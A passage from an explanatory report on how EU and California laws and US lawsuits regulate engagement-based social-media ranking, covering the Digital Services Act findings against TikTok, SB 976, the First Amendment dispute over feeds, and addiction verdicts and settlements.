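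On a platform that doesn't allow this, an outsider needs something like a browser extension, and many people won't keep one. Stray and colleagues report in their supplementary material that 17,095 people installed the extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. By January 10, 5,294 still had it. Some may have left because of worries about privacy or slow pages, and a ranking menu inside the app would be much easier to use. But few people use ranking controls of any kind, so the default ranking would probably still determine what most people see.

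Letting users choose their ranking works best when a bad feed harms only the person who chose it. Somebody who enjoys false rumours about a minority could pick the feed that shows the most rumours of that kind. Running a feed for millions of people also costs money, and a provider who paid for it with adverts would have much the same incentives as the platform.

### What the laws change

Legislators have so far regulated the risks a ranking creates, the data it uses or which ranking users see by default, but have avoided telling platforms what to maximise. Lawsuits make companies pay for the harm their rankings cause.

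| Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| EU: explain how the ranking works | What users know |
| EU: assess and reduce risks to society | The objective, indirectly |
| EU: offer a feed without profiling | The data, for users who choose that feed |
| California: SB 976 | The data and the default, for minors |
| California: law for under-16s signed in 2026 | The data and the default, for under-16s |
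| US lawsuits over addictive design | Liability for results |

### Europe regulates the risk

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their recommendations, and why. But an explanation can satisfy a reader without telling them much. For example, a platform might say that it considers likes and replies without revealing how much weight each one gets.

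The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone is like or will do. Article 34 also requires them to assess the risks their systems create, including risks to elections, minors and mental health. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, for example by adapting the recommender.

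In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, found that TikTok features such as infinite scroll could put people on "autopilot", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In July it made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram, and these also covered the platforms' personalised recommendations, as MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports.

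The third, on November 6, was about TikTok's recommender itself. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more the "For You" feed recommends it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes this as potentially harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, writes that TikTok had neither adequately assessed this "rabbit hole" risk nor done enough to reduce it, and expects the case to affect other large platforms with similar feeds.

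All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can reply before the Commission makes a final decision. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, so its fine could reach about $11 billion.

The November case comes closest to addressing the ranking objective, because every engagement-based recommender is designed to show teenagers more of what they already watch, whether those videos are about football or despair. TikTok could address the finding by limiting how many videos about despair it shows in a row, while still maximising the same quantity for everything else.

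Present EU law gives companies a general duty to reduce risk. The company has to find a remedy, and the regulator judges whether it is good enough. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, wants legislators to go further and set binding rules for design, citing Amnesty International's finding that children who engage with videos about mental health can end up with a feed full of depressive and suicidal content. Binding rules would be easier to enforce than a general duty, but legislators would need to know which designs are safer, and there is little good evidence on that for any particular feature.

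### California regulates the data

California's 2024 Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or orders users' posts based on information about the user or their device. Posts that a user has expressly asked for don't count, and neither do most search results. A company may not show such a feed to someone it knows is a minor unless a parent has given verifiable consent. It must also let parents limit time on the feed, with a default limit of an hour a day, and let them make a non-personalised feed the default. From January 2027, companies will have to assess whether their users are minors.

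The definition covers what goes into a ranking but not what the ranking maximises. A feed that ordered posts by total likes would seem to be legal for every teenager in California, even though it would still reward whatever gets the most reactions. A personalised feed that optimised perfectly for a teenager's well-being would need a parent's consent. The law uses personalisation as a proxy for compulsion, and like other proxies, it can fail to match what it stands for.

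NetChoice, a trade group that includes Google, Meta and X, challenged the law first. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the limits on feeds stand but blocked a provision on hiding like counts (Nelson, 2025, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*; EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*).

Google, Meta and TikTok then brought their own cases. On August 5, 2026, federal judge Edward Davila refused to block the limits (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Later that month he declined to suspend them during the appeal, because the companies had not shown that complying would do them irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). The appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit in November (Rijo, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California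 after court loss*, 2026). TikTok already limited under-18s' accounts to 60 minutes a day by default, so the parental consent rule is the larger change for TikTok.

In September 2026, California's governor signed a stricter law that forbids addictive feeds, endless scrolling and autoplay for anyone under 16, starting in January 2027. Google, Meta and TikTok have sued to stop it (Ortutay, 2026, *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*).

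### Is a ranking speech?

The companies mainly object that choosing what to show people is a form of speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government interference. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated the moderation of Facebook's feed and YouTube's homepage as editorial choices, like those of a newspaper. But in a footnote, the Court left open whether the same protection covers feeds that "respond solely to how users act online".

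Judge Davila ruled that the companies had not shown that their personalised feeds express anything. Meta bans hate speech because people at Meta have judged it to be bad, but YouTube shows someone a series of cat videos because a model has predicted that this person will watch them, without anyone at YouTube judging their content. In the judge's view, the feed is therefore only a "mirror" of the user's apparent interests.

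The companies replied that people made the important decisions, including the one to maximise engagement. The judge accepted this but ruled that such a decision doesn't by itself convey a message. The companies also argued that moderation and personalisation are too intertwined to separate. The judge disagreed, because each company first removes or demotes posts that break its rules and then uses predictions about the user to order the rest.

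The mirror comparison fits ranking formulas badly, since the same predictions about a user can produce different feeds depending on the weights that people at the company choose. Platforms also include quality scores in the formula that personalises the feed, so the two stages are less separate than the ruling suggests. But a human choice isn't always speech. A landlord who turns down the heating affects every tenant without telling them anything.

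Calvert objects in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026) that judgements about what is bad shouldn't get more protection than judgements about what people will find interesting. Calvert adds that the Supreme Court saw the platforms as applying their standards in their main feeds, which blend both kinds of judgement. A group of law professors has made a similar argument to the Ninth Circuit, according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026).

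Many critics of engagement ranking argue that it promotes particular values, which is awkward for them in this dispute because it is close to what the companies need to prove. A platform that gave weight to accuracy or civility would have a better claim to be expressing a view than one that only predicts clicks. If the ruling survives, American states may be freer to regulate a feed built purely on engagement than one built around social goals.

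A state would also struggle to impose such a goal itself. The Ninth Circuit blocked the provision on like counts because it depended on the content a platform displays. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. A law requiring platforms to rank civil posts above angry ones would probably face the same test, so American legislators have a legal reason to regulate data and defaults instead.

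The companies also argued that the law restricts minors' right to receive information. Davila answered that minors can still search for anything they want to see. However, they can only search for things they already know about. According to Rijo, TikTok said in its complaint that Americans uploaded more than seven billion videos to the service in 2025.

### What happens to the quality filters

Another objection to these laws is that ranking demotes spam, clickbait and unreliable sources. When Meta gave people a chronological feed in 2020, they saw more content from untrustworthy sources. A law that replaced ranking with chronological order could make feeds worse for the children it was meant to protect.

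SB 976 doesn't require chronological order, however. Suppose a platform scores each post as 10 times the chance that this user will reply, plus 3 times a quality score that is the same for everyone. The law restricts only the first part. The platform could drop that part and rank by quality alone, or apply the quality score to posts from accounts the user follows. Davila also stressed that platforms may still remove posts that break their rules. The DSA's option without profiling also permits rankings other than chronological order. A company that responds with an unfiltered chronological feed has chosen the easiest way to comply.

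Some protection depends on personal data, because a platform can't notice that a viewer has watched twenty diet videos in a row without a record of what that viewer has watched. In its case against TikTok, the European Commission in effect asks the company to watch for such sequences, whereas California's default removes the viewing history that leads to them. Without that history, a platform is unlikely to draw anyone into a rabbit hole, but it also can't treat a viewer with an eating disorder more carefully than other viewers.

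### Juries and settlements

American courts have also begun to hold companies responsible for what their designs do to people. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after Meta lost a case in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial, a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child, and Zuckerberg testified there about goals for time spent. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict. Meta appealed in July, according to the AP (2026).

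In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and add stronger protections for children, Ortutay reports. The settlement ended another trial and resolved claims by nearly every US state. TikTok settled with Alabama in September, and thousands of other cases continue.

Liability changes which objective costs a company least, although it doesn't prescribe one. An award of $6 million is trivial for Meta, but if one user in a million won such an award each year, the cost would be $6 per user. That is slightly more than the $5.60 per user that Facebook would lose by hiding toxic content, on the rough calculation above. A jury can also respond to severe harm to a few people, which the average effects in most experiments hide. But a jury decides about one person, so its verdict is weak evidence about how a feed affects users in general.

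The companies' usual defence is Section 230, a 1996 law that shields them from liability for what other people post. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit described it as a possible defence against liability but not immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* explains that lawyers had assumed that the more a feed is the company's own work, the less Section 230 should protect it and the more the First Amendment should. The ruling on SB 976 puts that assumption in doubt, because a feed might have neither protection.

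Lawsuits work less well for harms that are spread thinly or fall on people who don't use the service. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court declined to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against several platforms over children's mental health. A town that has lost its newspaper or become slightly more hostile would probably find it even harder to prove that a ranking formula was to blame. States can sue on behalf of the public, but the case Meta settled was about features that hold children's attention, so it gives platforms little reason to worry about hostility or false beliefs among adults.
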